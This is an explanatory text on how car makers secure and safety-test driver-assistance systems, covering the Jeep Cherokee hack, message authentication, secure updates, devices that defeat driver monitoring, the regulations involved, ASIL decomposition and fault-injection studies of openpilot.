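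In 2015, the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek showed that they could remotely take over some functions of a 2014 Jeep Cherokee, which led Fiat Chrysler (FCA) to recall about 1.4 million US vehicles. The radio's software had a flaw that could give outsiders access to "certain networked vehicle control systems", according to TruckCodex's *Recall 15V461000*, a copy of NHTSA's summary. *IMPORTANT SAFETY RECALL*, the letter FCA's US arm sent to owners, treats the risk of unauthorised access as a safety defect, although no part had broken. The recall was formally voluntary, but Matthews's *Jeep Hack* (2015) relays a report that the company acted under government pressure.

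FCA began notifying owners in August 2015. It had fixed 75% of the vehicles by its April 2016 report and nearly 99% by July 2017, leaving about 19,000 unrepaired, according to FCA's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2017). The company also applied "network-level security measures" against the same kind of remote manipulation, according to Auto Remarketing's *Fiat Chrysler issues recall for 1.4M units following hack report*. Such measures can protect cars whose owners have not yet installed an update.

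In 2016, the same researchers showed that someone with physical access to the car could defeat checks in its control units. SecurityWeek's *Researchers Hijack Jeep’s Steering, Brakes, Acceleration* quotes Fiat Chrysler's reply that this required extensive technical knowledge and "prolonged physical access". The company added that the test car lacked the recall update, but the researchers doubted that the update would have helped. They also worried that someone might find a way to exploit the same weaknesses remotely.

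Fiat Chrysler had a fair point about strangers, who rarely get hours alone with someone else's car. But owners have full physical access to their cars, and some want to change what the car does. Protections therefore have to deal with both remote intruders and owners who want to modify their own cars.

### Gateways

A gateway is a control unit that joins a car's separate networks and forwards only the messages on an approved list. The radio might be on one network and the brakes on another. If the gateway passes wheel speed to the radio but accepts no brake requests from it, an intruder who takes over the radio cannot brake the car. The gateway runs on a separate processor, so it independently monitors everything on the radio's side.

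The gateway does not protect against a device connected directly to the brakes' network, because that device's messages do not pass through it. The gateway also has to forward some commands for the car to work. If it lets the driver-assistance computer request steering, an intruder who controls that computer can request steering too. Finally, the gateway is a computer whose software can contain errors or change in an update.

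### Message authentication

Message authentication provides the proof of origin that CAN lacks. The sender and receiver share a secret key. The sender uses the key to calculate a short code from the message and a counter, then attaches the code to the message. The receiver repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the codes differ. The counter stops an old message from passing as a new one, and a sender without the key can only guess the code.

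If the code takes up three bytes of an eight-byte message and a counter takes up one, four bytes are left for data. Three bytes allow about 16.8 million different codes, so a single random guess is very unlikely to succeed. CAN FD, a newer version of the network, carries up to 64 bytes per message, which makes longer codes practical.

Authentication, like the signatures on Tesla's app commands, shows who sent a command but not whether it is safe. If the driving computer misreads the road, it still attaches a valid authentication code to its mistaken request, and the steering controller accepts it. The controller also accepts commands from an intruder who has taken over the driving computer, because that computer holds the key. Where several units share one key, the code shows only that one of them sent the command.

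A steering controller therefore needs authentication, because a torque cap alone would let any unit on the network steer up to the cap. It also needs the cap, because a genuine but faulty computer could otherwise steer as hard as the motor allows. Neither measure protects a speed-dependent limit from a speed reading that was already wrong when the sender attached the authentication code.

Rejecting messages can also disable legitimate functions. If a workshop replaces a control unit and installs the wrong key, the steering controller will reject every request from it and lane centering will not work. An intruder could flood the network so that genuine messages arrive late. Authentication cannot prevent this, so the controller still has to end assistance in a way the driver can handle.

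### Secure start-up and signed updates

Authentication is of little use if someone has replaced the program that holds the key. Secure start-up guards against this. When a control unit powers up, a small program in read-only memory checks the digital signature on the next program before running it. That program checks the one after it, and so on. The manufacturer creates each signature with a private key, and the car holds only the matching public key, which can check signatures but not create them.

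If a check fails, the unit can block the altered software from running. This is safest before the car moves off, because a steering controller that shut down on the motorway would cause the sudden loss of assistance that its designers try to avoid. Secure start-up usually checks the software only at power-up, so it does not detect later changes to the program in working memory. It also checks only what the manufacturer included in the signature. If the signature covers the program but not its table of torque limits, somebody could change the limits and the unit would still start normally.

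With signed updates, the car makes the same check when new software arrives and rejects any update that an outsider has written or altered, whether it came over the air or through a workshop tool. It should also reject old versions, because an outdated update can have a valid signature and still contain a known flaw.

A correctly signed update can still be unsafe. The version of FSD that rolled through stop junctions came from Tesla, so a signature check would not have rejected it. Signing also concentrates risk in the manufacturer's private key, since anyone who stole it could produce software that a whole fleet would accept.

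### Diagnostic access and intrusion detection

Workshop technicians sometimes need functions that drivers don't, such as operating the brake valves one at a time to remove air from the system or installing new software in a control unit. Restricted diagnostic access lets anyone read fault codes but requires a credential for the riskier functions. The controller should also refuse those functions while the car is moving, which again depends on a correct speed reading.

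This prevents accidents and casual tampering, but it does not stop someone with a stolen credential or someone who misuses a genuine one. The 2016 Jeep research is a good reason not to rely on a check inside one control unit. A credential that expires, or that works for only one car, does less damage if it leaks.

Intrusion detection monitors for signs that another protection has failed, such as a message that arrives too often or a speed that conflicts with other sensors. It does not block anything by itself, but it can reveal an attack that nobody anticipated. Reports from many cars can also show the manufacturer a pattern that no single car would reveal.

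Designers are cautious about letting an intrusion detector block messages, because it can raise false alarms. At 2,000 messages a second, a detector that wrongly flagged one message in a million would raise about seven false alarms an hour. If each one blocked a brake request, the detector would be more dangerous than most intruders. It is safer to record the event, alert the manufacturer and withdraw optional functions gradually, while the driver's own brakes and steering keep working.

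### What the law requires

The main international rules require manufacturers to manage security risks but mostly leave the choice of protections to them.

| Rule | What the manufacturer must do | What the rule leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 155 | Run an approved cybersecurity management system, assess the risks to each vehicle type, and monitor and respond to attacks | Which protections to use, if the authority accepts the reasoning |
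| UN Regulation 156 | Run an approved system for managing updates, protect them from tampering and check their effect on existing approvals | Whether a change within the approval makes the car drive better |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | Follow an engineering process for security, from first design to the end of support | Particular technologies; the standard is not itself a law |
| UN Regulation 171 | Take "effective measures" against foreseeable misuse and unauthorised modification | What counts as effective |

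In the European Union, Regulations 155 and 156 have applied to all new cars since July 2024. Manufacturers often use ISO/SAE 21434 to show that their process meets Regulation 155. The United States applies neither regulation and relies on voluntary guidance from NHTSA and on recalls, as in the Jeep case.

UNECE Regulation 171 defines a software identification number that represents the software relevant to a car's approval. An inspector can compare this number with the approved one. But an altered program could report the original number, so Regulation 156 requires manufacturers to protect the number from unauthorised changes too.

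In February 2025, two Chinese government bodies issued a joint notice on market access, recalls and over-the-air updates for cars with driver assistance, according to CMS's *MIIT and SAMR Further Strengthening the Administration of Automobile Product Admission*.

### Devices that defeat driver monitoring

Some owners leave the software unaltered but attach a device to the car that makes an absent or inattentive driver look attentive. In June 2018, NHTSA ordered a company to stop selling the Autopilot Buddy, a product marketed as a "nag reduction device" for Teslas. NHTSA's *CONSUMER ADVISORY* (2018) describes the product's main function as disabling the feature that warns drivers when it does not detect their hands on the wheel. NHTSA treated the product as motor vehicle equipment, which the agency can regulate even when another company makes the car. The seller had ten days to certify that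 it had ended US sales, according to WHDH.

Network security does little against a device like this. The sensor and its message are genuine and any authentication code is correct, but the sensor is measuring something other than a driver. One false input can also defeat several protections at once. Regulation 171 requires a system to warn a disengaged driver and eventually to stop the car if the driver does not respond. If the system wrongly detects an engaged driver, it will do neither.

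The best remedy is to add a second kind of evidence, such as a camera that watches the driver's eyes, because a device that fools a steering wheel sensor may not fool the camera. UNECE's introduction to Regulation 171 allows monitoring of hands, eyes or both, so a manufacturer can rely on only one. But the regulation also covers "reasonably foreseeable misuse", and after NHTSA's public order in 2018, a manufacturer would struggle to argue that it could not foresee these devices.

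In an extreme case in China, a man named Wang drank alcohol, switched on his car's assistance system, moved to the passenger seat and fell asleep. He had installed a device that mimicked a grip on the steering wheel, according to eNCA's *China top court says drivers responsible despite autonomous technology*. The car stopped near his destination and blocked the road, where passers-by found him. A court in Zhejiang convicted him of dangerous driving in September 2025, sentenced him to a month and a half in detention and fined him 4,000 yuan (about $580).

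China's Supreme People's Court made this a guiding case for lower courts to follow in similar cases in February 2026. Xinhua's *China's top court clarifies driver liability in cases involving assisted driving tech* (2026) reports that a driver who uses such a device bears full legal responsibility, even when outside the driver's seat. The ruling may deter other drivers, but it does not improve a car's ability to detect an empty seat.

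Chinese regulators are also placing duties on manufacturers. In 2025 the industry ministry demanded that manufacturers prevent drivers from disabling driver monitoring, according to Carscoops. That September it published draft rules that would require driver monitoring and a way to stop the car safely if the driver is inattentive. By then, about 63% of new cars sold in China had assisted driving, according to Caixin Global (2025). In July 2026 the ministry announced a mandatory standard for these systems, to take effect on 1 January 2027, according to AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China issues mandatory standard for combined driver assistance systems* (2026).

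A Democratic member of the US Congress urged NHTSA in September 2026 to act on the misuse of Tesla's Autopilot and FSD, according to Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026). *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (Popa, 2026) reports that the request followed footage of 43 Tesla drivers asleep at the wheel. Footage of a sleeping driver does not show whether a device defeated the driver monitoring or the monitoring failed on its own, and a ban on such devices would help only in the first case.

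### Unauthorised activation in South Korea

In South Korea, only US-made Model S, Model X and Cybertruck vehicles may use FSD, but some owners of other models, such as the Chinese-made Model Y, used unofficial devices to switch it on when Tesla had not enabled it. The Asia Business Daily's *Tesla's Unauthorized Full Self-Driving Activation Prompts Investigation Request* reports that Tesla Korea told the transport ministry about a software vulnerability in late March 2026. When Tesla detected an unauthorised activation, it deactivated the function remotely. Attempts fell sharply in April, but some continued, so the ministry asked the police to investigate.

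In October, Seoul police referred 80 people to prosecutors and seized 21 devices. Some suspects had built the devices from open-source material and others had bought them from abroad, according to Seoul Shinmun's *테슬라 ‘FSD’ 비인가 장치에 불법 제작까지…80명 무더기 송치* (2026).

The ministry says a car with unauthorised FSD fails safety standards, so nobody may drive it on the road, and it treats the activation itself as illegal modification of safety-relevant software, Digital Today reports. The maximum penalty is two years in prison or a fine of 20 million won (about $13,600). Kim Pil-su, an automotive engineering professor quoted in The Investor, estimates that the price difference between a US-made Tesla and a Chinese-made one is roughly the same as that fine, before the 8 to 9 million won that FSD costs.

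Whether using FSD is legal in this case depends partly on trade law. A free trade agreement exempts the US-made cars from Korean safety certification, so their permission to use FSD does not mean they passed a Korean test that the others failed. Still, if an owner can switch on a function that the manufacturer has disabled, regulators cannot assume that cars on the road match the ones they approved.

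### The dispute over locked networks

Any protection that keeps out intruders can also keep out independent mechanics, researchers and makers of add-on systems. Manufacturers argue that attackers could exploit any access given to outsiders, and that regulators and courts will hold the manufacturer responsible. Regulation 155 strengthens their case because it obliges them to control this risk. Critics answer that whoever controls access also decides who may repair a car, and at what price.

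The conflict over repair should be the easiest to settle, because a mechanic needs to read data, run tests on a parked car and pair a replacement part with the car's keys, none of which requires permission to steer at motorway speed. Massachusetts voters approved a law in 2020 that would give independent workshops remote access to vehicle data and some commands. In June 2023, NHTSA objected that such access could let attackers manipulate steering or brakes from a distance. Two months later it accepted a version in which the workshop connects by short-range wireless, so a mechanic beside the car can do the work but an attacker in another city cannot use the connection.

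Congress has been considering a national rule on vehicle repair. Fleet Maintenance's *House committee advances Motor Vehicle Modernization Act, which includes R2R provisions* reports that the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the Motor Vehicle Modernization Act of 2026 by 48 votes to 1. The bill would turn existing voluntary repair agreements into law and let the Federal Trade Commission penalise manufacturers that break them. The commission would also study whether technical or legal barriers keep independent workshops from getting data, parts and diagnostic tools, according to Ratchet+Wrench's *House Advances Motor Vehicle Modernization Act of 2026 for Full Vote*. The repair provisions are narrower than those of an earlier bill, the REPAIR Act.

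The bill would also have NHTSA study how the ten most common legal vehicle modifications affect driver assistance. According to SEMA News, the aftermarket industry supports this because owners and workshops need to know whether the systems still work after someone fits, for example, a bumper with a winch or a bike rack. The bill's sponsors present it as a way to protect both the freedom to modify a car and confidence in its safety systems (*Harshbarger, Obernolte, Torres & Vasquez Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect Consumer Choice*, Diana Harshbarger's office, 2025). A new bumper can block or misalign a sensor even if the software is unchanged, so the study would be useful whatever Congress decides about locked networks.

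After the 2016 Jeep work, Fiat Chrysler objected to disclosures that could help people gain unauthorised access, and said the findings no longer qualified for its reward programme because the researchers had chosen to publish outside it. Giving a manufacturer time to fix a flaw before publication is sensible, but outside researchers exposed the flaw behind the 2015 recall, which had been in vehicles since the 2013 model year. Secrecy also makes it harder to judge a manufacturer's claims. Popa reports that Tesla asked to keep the safety file behind FSD's European approval sealed.

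Add-on systems are the hardest case because they need to send driving commands. If the steering controller accepts only authenticated requests, openpilot cannot steer the car without the key, however good its command filter is. The same requirement stops a badly modified version from steering, which comma.ai's own rules for modified versions cannot guarantee. Authentication cannot determine whether a version's limits are good, because the key only identifies the sender.

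A manufacturer could offer add-on makers a separate authenticated interface. The steering and brake controllers would enforce low torque and acceleration limits specific to that interface, and the manufacturer could withdraw one developer's access without affecting the others. Manufacturers have little commercial reason to do this, since an add-on may compete with their own assistance systems. They also have a legitimate safety concern, because low limits would not make an add-on stop for a stationary car. Someone would still have to assess how the add-on drives and decide who is responsible for a crash.

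## How the layers are combined and tested

A car needs several protections because each one addresses only some failures. A car with a torque cap and message authentication, for example, can still fail to detect a stationary lorry or misread a lane marking. Engineers choose the protections by starting with the ways the car could hurt someone and working back to the parts that could cause that harm. Carmakers rarely publish this analysis, so the NHTSA study of a generic lane-centering system is a useful example.

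### From hazard to requirement

Becker and colleagues listed 24 functions of the system, such as finding the left lane marking or calculating the steering torque. For each, they asked what would happen if it was missing, too strong, too weak, intermittent, in the wrong direction, unrequested or stuck. They found 153 malfunctions, of which 113 could lead to a hazard.

They also used systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which looks for commands that are dangerous in a particular situation, whether or not a part has failed. For example, switching off lane centering is hazardous when the driver is looking away but not when the driver is ready to steer. They identified 48 unsafe actions and 1,005 possible causes, of which only 29 were software errors and 312 were external disturbances, such as electromagnetic interference. These counts do not measure likelihood, since one software error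 could occur more often than all the kinds of interference together.

The analysts used the two methods to identify five hazards. They rated each hazard in driving situations that differed in speed, type of road, manoeuvre and the presence of pedestrians, and kept the worst rating. They then set a safety goal of preventing each hazard, and derived requirements for particular parts from each goal.

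| Hazard | ASIL with an engaged driver | One of the requirements |
|---|---|---|
| The system steers too little and the car leaves its lane | B | Calculate the necessary steering within a set time |
| The system steers too much and the car leaves its lane | D | Enter a safe state and notify the driver if the calculated torque exceeds its limit |
| The system switches off unexpectedly | B | Confirm that the driver has time to take over even without a warning |
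| Control passes badly between driver and system | B | Limit the system's authority so that it does not significantly hinder the driver |
| The system obstructs another one, such as stability control | B | Coordinate steering requests with the other system |

If the design does not ensure that the driver stays engaged, all five hazards rate D. Driver monitoring therefore lowers four of the five ratings. If the monitoring is easy to fool, engineers may have built the protections against those four hazards to a standard that is too low.

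The study derived 47 functional safety requirements and 26 additional ones on matters such as cybersecurity and sensor calibration. Twenty of the 47 concern the lane-centering control module. Only one concerns the power supply, but it supports all five safety goals. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) explains that a requirement inherits the highest ASIL of the goals it supports. The power supply therefore has to meet ASIL D.

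The rating then affects how engineers build the part. According to *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017), the standard highly recommends graceful degradation at ASIL C, so that a program keeps its most important functions after a software error. At ASIL D it also highly recommends independent redundancy, with separate software running in parallel.

### How quickly a protection must act

A protection also has to act before the fault becomes dangerous, within what engineers call the fault-tolerant time interval. Becker and colleagues note that this interval is well under a second for many serious malfunctions, but their requirements don't specify exact times.

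Suppose a steering fault suddenly accelerates a car sideways at 6 m/s², and the car has 0.8 metres of space on each side in its lane. If a monitor cuts the motor's torque after 0.1 seconds, the car has moved only 0.03 metres but is drifting sideways at 0.6 metres per second. Assume that the wheels then straighten, the drift continues, and the driver responds to a warning by starting to steer 0.7 seconds later. By then the car has moved 0.45 metres, and the driver can stop the drift within the lane.

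If the cut-off takes 0.2 seconds, the car drifts at 1.2 metres per second and moves 0.96 metres before the driver responds, by which time it has crossed the line. The extra tenth of a second in the electronics makes a collision possible where there would otherwise have been only a scare.

Engineers divide the available time among the parts. Out of 100 milliseconds, they might allow 40 for detecting the fault, 20 for sending the message and 40 for the motor's torque to fall to zero. A monitor that checks the torque only every 50 milliseconds would then be too slow, however accurate it was.

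### Splitting a requirement

In ISO 26262, ASIL decomposition means dividing a safety requirement between independent elements. One element can keep the full rating, or both can have lower ones. *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020) lists the permitted splits: D into C plus A or B plus B, C into B plus A, and B into A plus A. The method helps when a designer has to use an existing part that wasn't developed to the standard.

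Suppose lane centering must never apply more than 3 newton-metres, and the requirement is ASIL D. A designer could split the requirement between a limit in the driving computer and the cap in the steering controller, each rated ASIL B. Each element must be able to meet the requirement alone, as *A Method towards the Systematic Architecting of Functionally Safe Automated Driving* (2019) points out. If the limit in the driving computer is 5 newton-metres, the split is invalid, because only the steering controller would block a request for 4 newton-metres.

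The two elements must also be sufficiently independent. This requires freedom from interference, meaning that a fault in one element cannot make another fail. For example, a display program might overwrite the memory that holds a torque limit, or use so much processor time that the limit check runs late. Memory protection and guaranteed processor time can prevent these faults. Freedom from interference may be enough for programs with different ratings to share a processor, but decomposition also requires that no common cause can plausibly make both elements fail.

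To establish that, engineers trace the power supplies, clocks, sensors, networks, software and specifications that each element depends on. Where the two elements share a dependency, engineers have to show that its failure cannot defeat both protections, or that something else will catch the failure in time. Two separate processors are therefore not enough if both receive the same wrong speed. Engineers still have to integrate and test the combined design to the original ASIL, because the split lowers the elements' ratings without reducing the danger.

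Most of this analysis happens before a car goes on sale, but later updates can introduce new connections. *Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems* (2026) describes earlier research in which the system checks while running that its redundant parts are independent, and sets up suitable monitoring and voting. This could help with cars that change after sale, although such a check can find only the kinds of dependence its designers anticipated.

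### When two layers fail together

An illustrative calculation shows why independence matters. Suppose a car has two protections, and each fails once in every 1,000 times the car needs it. If the failures are independent, the probability that both fail together is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million.

Now suppose that 5% of each protection's failures have a cause that also disables the other. The probability of a joint failure becomes:

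(0.05 × 0.001) + (0.95 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.000051

That is about 5 in 100,000, roughly 50 times higher, and nearly all of it comes from shared causes. A third protection with the same weakness would barely help, because the shared cause would disable all three. Reducing the shared portion from 5% to 1% would cut joint failures by almost four-fifths.

| Shared cause | How it can defeat two protections | Possible remedy |
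|---|---|---|
| Power supply | A voltage dip resets both controllers | Separate supplies, with a safe response to losing either |
| Speed signal | A reading that is too low raises both torque limits | A second speed source, such as the drive motor |
| Software library | The same calculation error appears in both programs | A separately written calculation in one of them |
| Configuration file | One wrong entry loosens both limits | Separate files, plus a fixed maximum that neither can change |

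Having two programmers write the same calculation separately helps less if both work from the same mistaken specification. Someone also has to check the specification against the real car.

Independence also reduces the amount of testing needed. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the methods behind BMW's first level 3 system, which can drive in motorway traffic jams without the driver watching. In one of the paper's simplified examples, a car brakes for a pedestrian if at least two of its three sensors detect the person. In 1,000 encounters, the camera never misses the pedestrian, the lidar misses once and the radar misses twice.

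Allowing for the uncertainty in small numbers, the three sensors fail in an estimated 1, 2 and 3 encounters per 1,000. If the failures are independent, at least two sensors fail together in about 1.1 encounters per 100,000. Testing only the complete system would take about 100,000 successful stops to support the same estimate, so assuming independence reduces the data needed by a factor of 100.

The independence assumption is also the weakest part of the estimate. If heavy spray blinded all three sensors once in 10,000 encounters, the true failure rate would be about ten times the estimate, but 1,000 encounters would have a 90% chance of including no such case. Engineers therefore have to look for shared causes of failure deliberately, for example by testing all three sensors in spray. Werling and colleagues assume independence only for a first analysis and examine dependence separately.

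### What trouble-free miles can show

As a statistical rule of thumb, a system that completes a road test without a failure could still have a true failure rate as high as about three failures in that many hours, at 95% confidence. For example, 1,000 hours without a failure do not rule out an average of one failure every 333 hours.

Road testing works well for fairly common failures that a driver can handle. Werling and colleagues give the example of a lane-keeping system that may fail to keep its lane once every 1,000 hours. Showing this would take about 3,000 hours without a failure, which ten cars could drive in 38 days at eight hours a day.

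Road testing works badly for rare, severe failures. In an example from Werling and colleagues, human drivers cause 150 severe or fatal injuries in a billion hours. To show that a system does at least as well, testers would need about 20 million hours without such an injury. A fleet of 1,000 cars driving eight hours a day would take almost seven years, and a significant software update could make much of the evidence out of date. Werling and colleagues call this problem the "Approval Trap".

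One proposal for level 2 systems is to use a steering limiter, built to ASIL D, to prevent movements too violent for a driver to control. Field tests then only have to show that the milder errors, which the driver must correct, are rare enough.

Even rare errors add up across a fleet. If a million cars each use such a system for 300 hours a year, and lane-keeping fails once every 1,000 hours, drivers need to respond to 300,000 failures a year. If they missed one in 1,000, 300 failures a year would go uncorrected.

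### Injecting faults

In fault injection, testers cause rare failures on purpose instead of waiting for them to happen. They might cut a sensor's power, delay a message or corrupt a stored value, and then check whether the car responds safely and soon enough. These tests show what happens after a fault, but engineers need separate evidence of how often the fault will occur.

Becker and colleagues outline seven test scenarios for lane centering. In one, the car follows its lane at 40 to 100 km/h when a fault appears in the control module, a sensor or the connection to the steering. To pass, the system has to detect the fault and keep the car in its lane, or enter the appropriate safe state. Testers can use the same faults on a design that does not keep the driver engaged, but that system may have to keep steering for a set time before it hands over control.

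Many of these tests are too dangerous for the road. Pure simulation can cover thousands of cases at low cost, but it may leave out delays and electrical faults in the real parts. In hardware-in-the-loop testing, engineers connect the real control unit to a computer that simulates the rest of the car and the road. The computer sends the unit realistic sensor signals and responds to its commands. They can, for example, interrupt the unit's power in a simulated bend at 120 km/h and measure how long the cut-off takes. If the simulated tyres or steering motor are inaccurate, the result may not match a real car, so engineers also need trials on a closed track.

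Regression tests repeat earlier checks after every change to confirm that the limits still work. For a cap of 3 newton-metres, the tests should try values just below, at and just above 3, in both directions. They should also check how fast the torque may change, what happens when the driver brakes, and what the controller does if the speed signal disappears. The tests should run on the finished software with its configuration files, because a correct program can load a wrong limit.

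### Early tests of openpilot

*Experimental Resilience Assessment of An Open-Source Driving Agent* (Rubaiyat, Qin and Alemzadeh, 2018) simulated faults in the sensor data that openpilot received. It used STPA to choose moments when a wrong command would be especially dangerous, such as when the car was closing in on another vehicle. The conditions for a fault arose in 3,678 of 5,640 runs, and 1,316 of those led to a hazard. In 30.5% of the hazardous cases, openpilot gave the driver no alert.

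When alerts appeared, they came an average of 2.7 to 6.1 seconds before the hazard, depending on the scenario. That is usually enough time for a driver to respond, so the missing alerts were the bigger problem.

The study also shows that two sensors can provide little redundancy. openpilot measured the distance to the car ahead with both radar and a camera, but its cruise control relied mainly on the radar. Errors in the camera's measurement caused no hazards, but when the radar was wrong, the software did not use the camera's correct measurement to overrule it, and collisions occurred.

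Hazards followed 36% of the faults that took effect when their timing was chosen carefully, only modestly more than the 29% with random timing. The tests used a very old version of openpilot, and the researchers had to write their own lane detector because comma.ai had not published its vision software.

### Which protections prevented crashes

Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025) tested several protections together in *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*. They connected openpilot 0.9.7 to a driving simulator and reproduced the effects of printed patterns that mislead its camera. These patterns caused errors in openpilot's estimate of the distance to the car ahead, its planned path, or both. The team tested each of these three kinds of error in six traffic scenarios from two starting distances, with ten repetitions of each combination,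 for a total of 360 runs per set of protections.

The simulated driver normally took 2.5 seconds to react. A command check applied the same acceleration and braking limits as openpilot's filter. The emergency braking system used either the same faulty distance data as openpilot or independent data. Without any of these protections, every run with an injected error ended in an accident. The table gives the share of accidents that each combination prevented.

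| Protections | Wrong distance | Wrong path | Both errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | 40% | 48% | 69% |
| Driver and command check | 45% | 46% | 38% |
| Emergency braking, shared data | 19% | 40% | 26% |
| Emergency braking, independent data | 100% | 41% | 42% |
| Driver, check and braking with shared data | 51% | 47% | 50% |
| Driver, check and braking with independent data | 100% | 53% | 52% |

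The clearest result is in the distance column, where emergency braking prevented every accident when it had its own data but only 19% when it shared openpilot's error. The braking system was the same in both cases, so the difference directly measures the harm from a common cause.

Emergency braking also prevented about 40% of the accidents caused by a wrong path, although it is not designed for that purpose. The car often accelerated towards the vehicle ahead, and emergency braking stopped the car before it left the lane. The command check made little difference to either error alone, as expected, because it cannot detect whether a permitted command suits the road.

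With both errors, the driver alone prevented 69% of accidents, but the full set of protections prevented only 52% at best. Chen and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to emergency braking taking priority over the simulated driver, who was better at preventing lane departures. But the driver and command check prevented only 38% without emergency braking, so priority cannot be the whole explanation. The team did not test the driver and emergency braking without the check, so the results do not separate the effect of the check from that of emergency braking. In a real car, the driver's steering and braking do not pass through openpilot's filter, so part of the drop may come from how the simulation combined the driver's inputs with the filter.

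Faster driver reactions helped most when the path was wrong. A driver who reacted in one second prevented 78% of those accidents, compared with 40% for a driver who took 3.5 seconds. Even without injected errors, openpilot crashed in 10 of 20 runs in which the car ahead suddenly braked to a stop.

These percentages do not predict crash rates on the road. The researchers injected errors that had already got past the neural network, but many real patterns would not fool it. Their simulated driver followed fixed rules, and a real driver might freeze, swerve or notice the problem earlier. The comparison between shared and independent data is more reliable than any single percentage, because these limitations apply to both cases.

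### Faults in the network's memory

Radiation or low voltage can occasionally change a stored bit in computer memory. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied such errors in *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* by changing two bits at a time in openpilot's neural network and simulating the resulting drive.

Randomly chosen changes caused no accidents and almost no hazards beyond those in fault-free runs. When the researchers chose which bits to change and when to change them for the greatest effect, 24.5% of runs ended in a forward collision and 61% in a side collision. In a smaller test with two scenarios on the much newer openpilot 0.10.3, selected faults caused forward collisions in 27.5% of runs. The paper describes no simulated driver who could intervene.

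The random result suggests that any one accidental error is unlikely to be dangerous, but random testing can miss many dangerous faults. A modern system can have more than 53 billion possible two-bit faults. Even if 400 random trials caused no accidents, 0.75% of these faults, about 400 million, could still be dangerous.

Zhao and colleagues add that such faults can delay or suppress hazard warnings, so one memory error could both make the car steer wrongly and keep the driver from being warned. Common error-correcting memory can detect a two-bit error but not repair it, so a good design would treat such an error as a fault, alert the driver through a separate path and reload the network before allowing it to drive again.

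### The cost of another layer

Any protection that can intervene may sometimes do so when it shouldn't. If each of five monitors causes one false intervention per 1,000 hours, and any of them can act alone, the driver experiences one every 200 hours on average. False interventions can cause rear-end collisions, and they lead drivers to ignore warnings or switch the system off. Becker and colleagues therefore include a requirement to limit false fault detection.

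Voting can reduce both missed dangers and unnecessary braking. Suppose three independent monitors each give the wrong answer once in 1,000 decisions, whether a danger is present or not. If any one of them can trigger braking, they miss a danger only once in a billion decisions, but they brake unnecessarily about three times in 1,000. If two have to agree, both errors fall to about three in a million. This is usually a better compromise, but it requires three really independent monitors, and waiting for agreement takes time.

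A new layer can also prevent one kind of accident while making others more common. Chen and colleagues tested a machine-learning model that took over when its commands differed too much from openpilot's. When the distance was wrong, the model reduced forward collisions from 82.5% of runs to 1.7%, but accidents in which the car left its lane or hit a vehicle alongside rose from 17.5% to 65.8%. A test that counted only forward collisions would not have shown this increase.

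The number of possible conflicts grows faster than the number of layers. Doubling the layers from three to six raises the number of pairs from three to 15, and engineers need a rule for each pair that can act at the same time. Uber and Volvo had no such rule for their two braking systems before the Tempe crash. Another layer is most likely to be worth the extra work if it uses different information from the existing ones and covers a failure they would miss. A third torque check that relies on the same speed signal as the first two adds another source of false interventions but very little protection when that signal is wrong.
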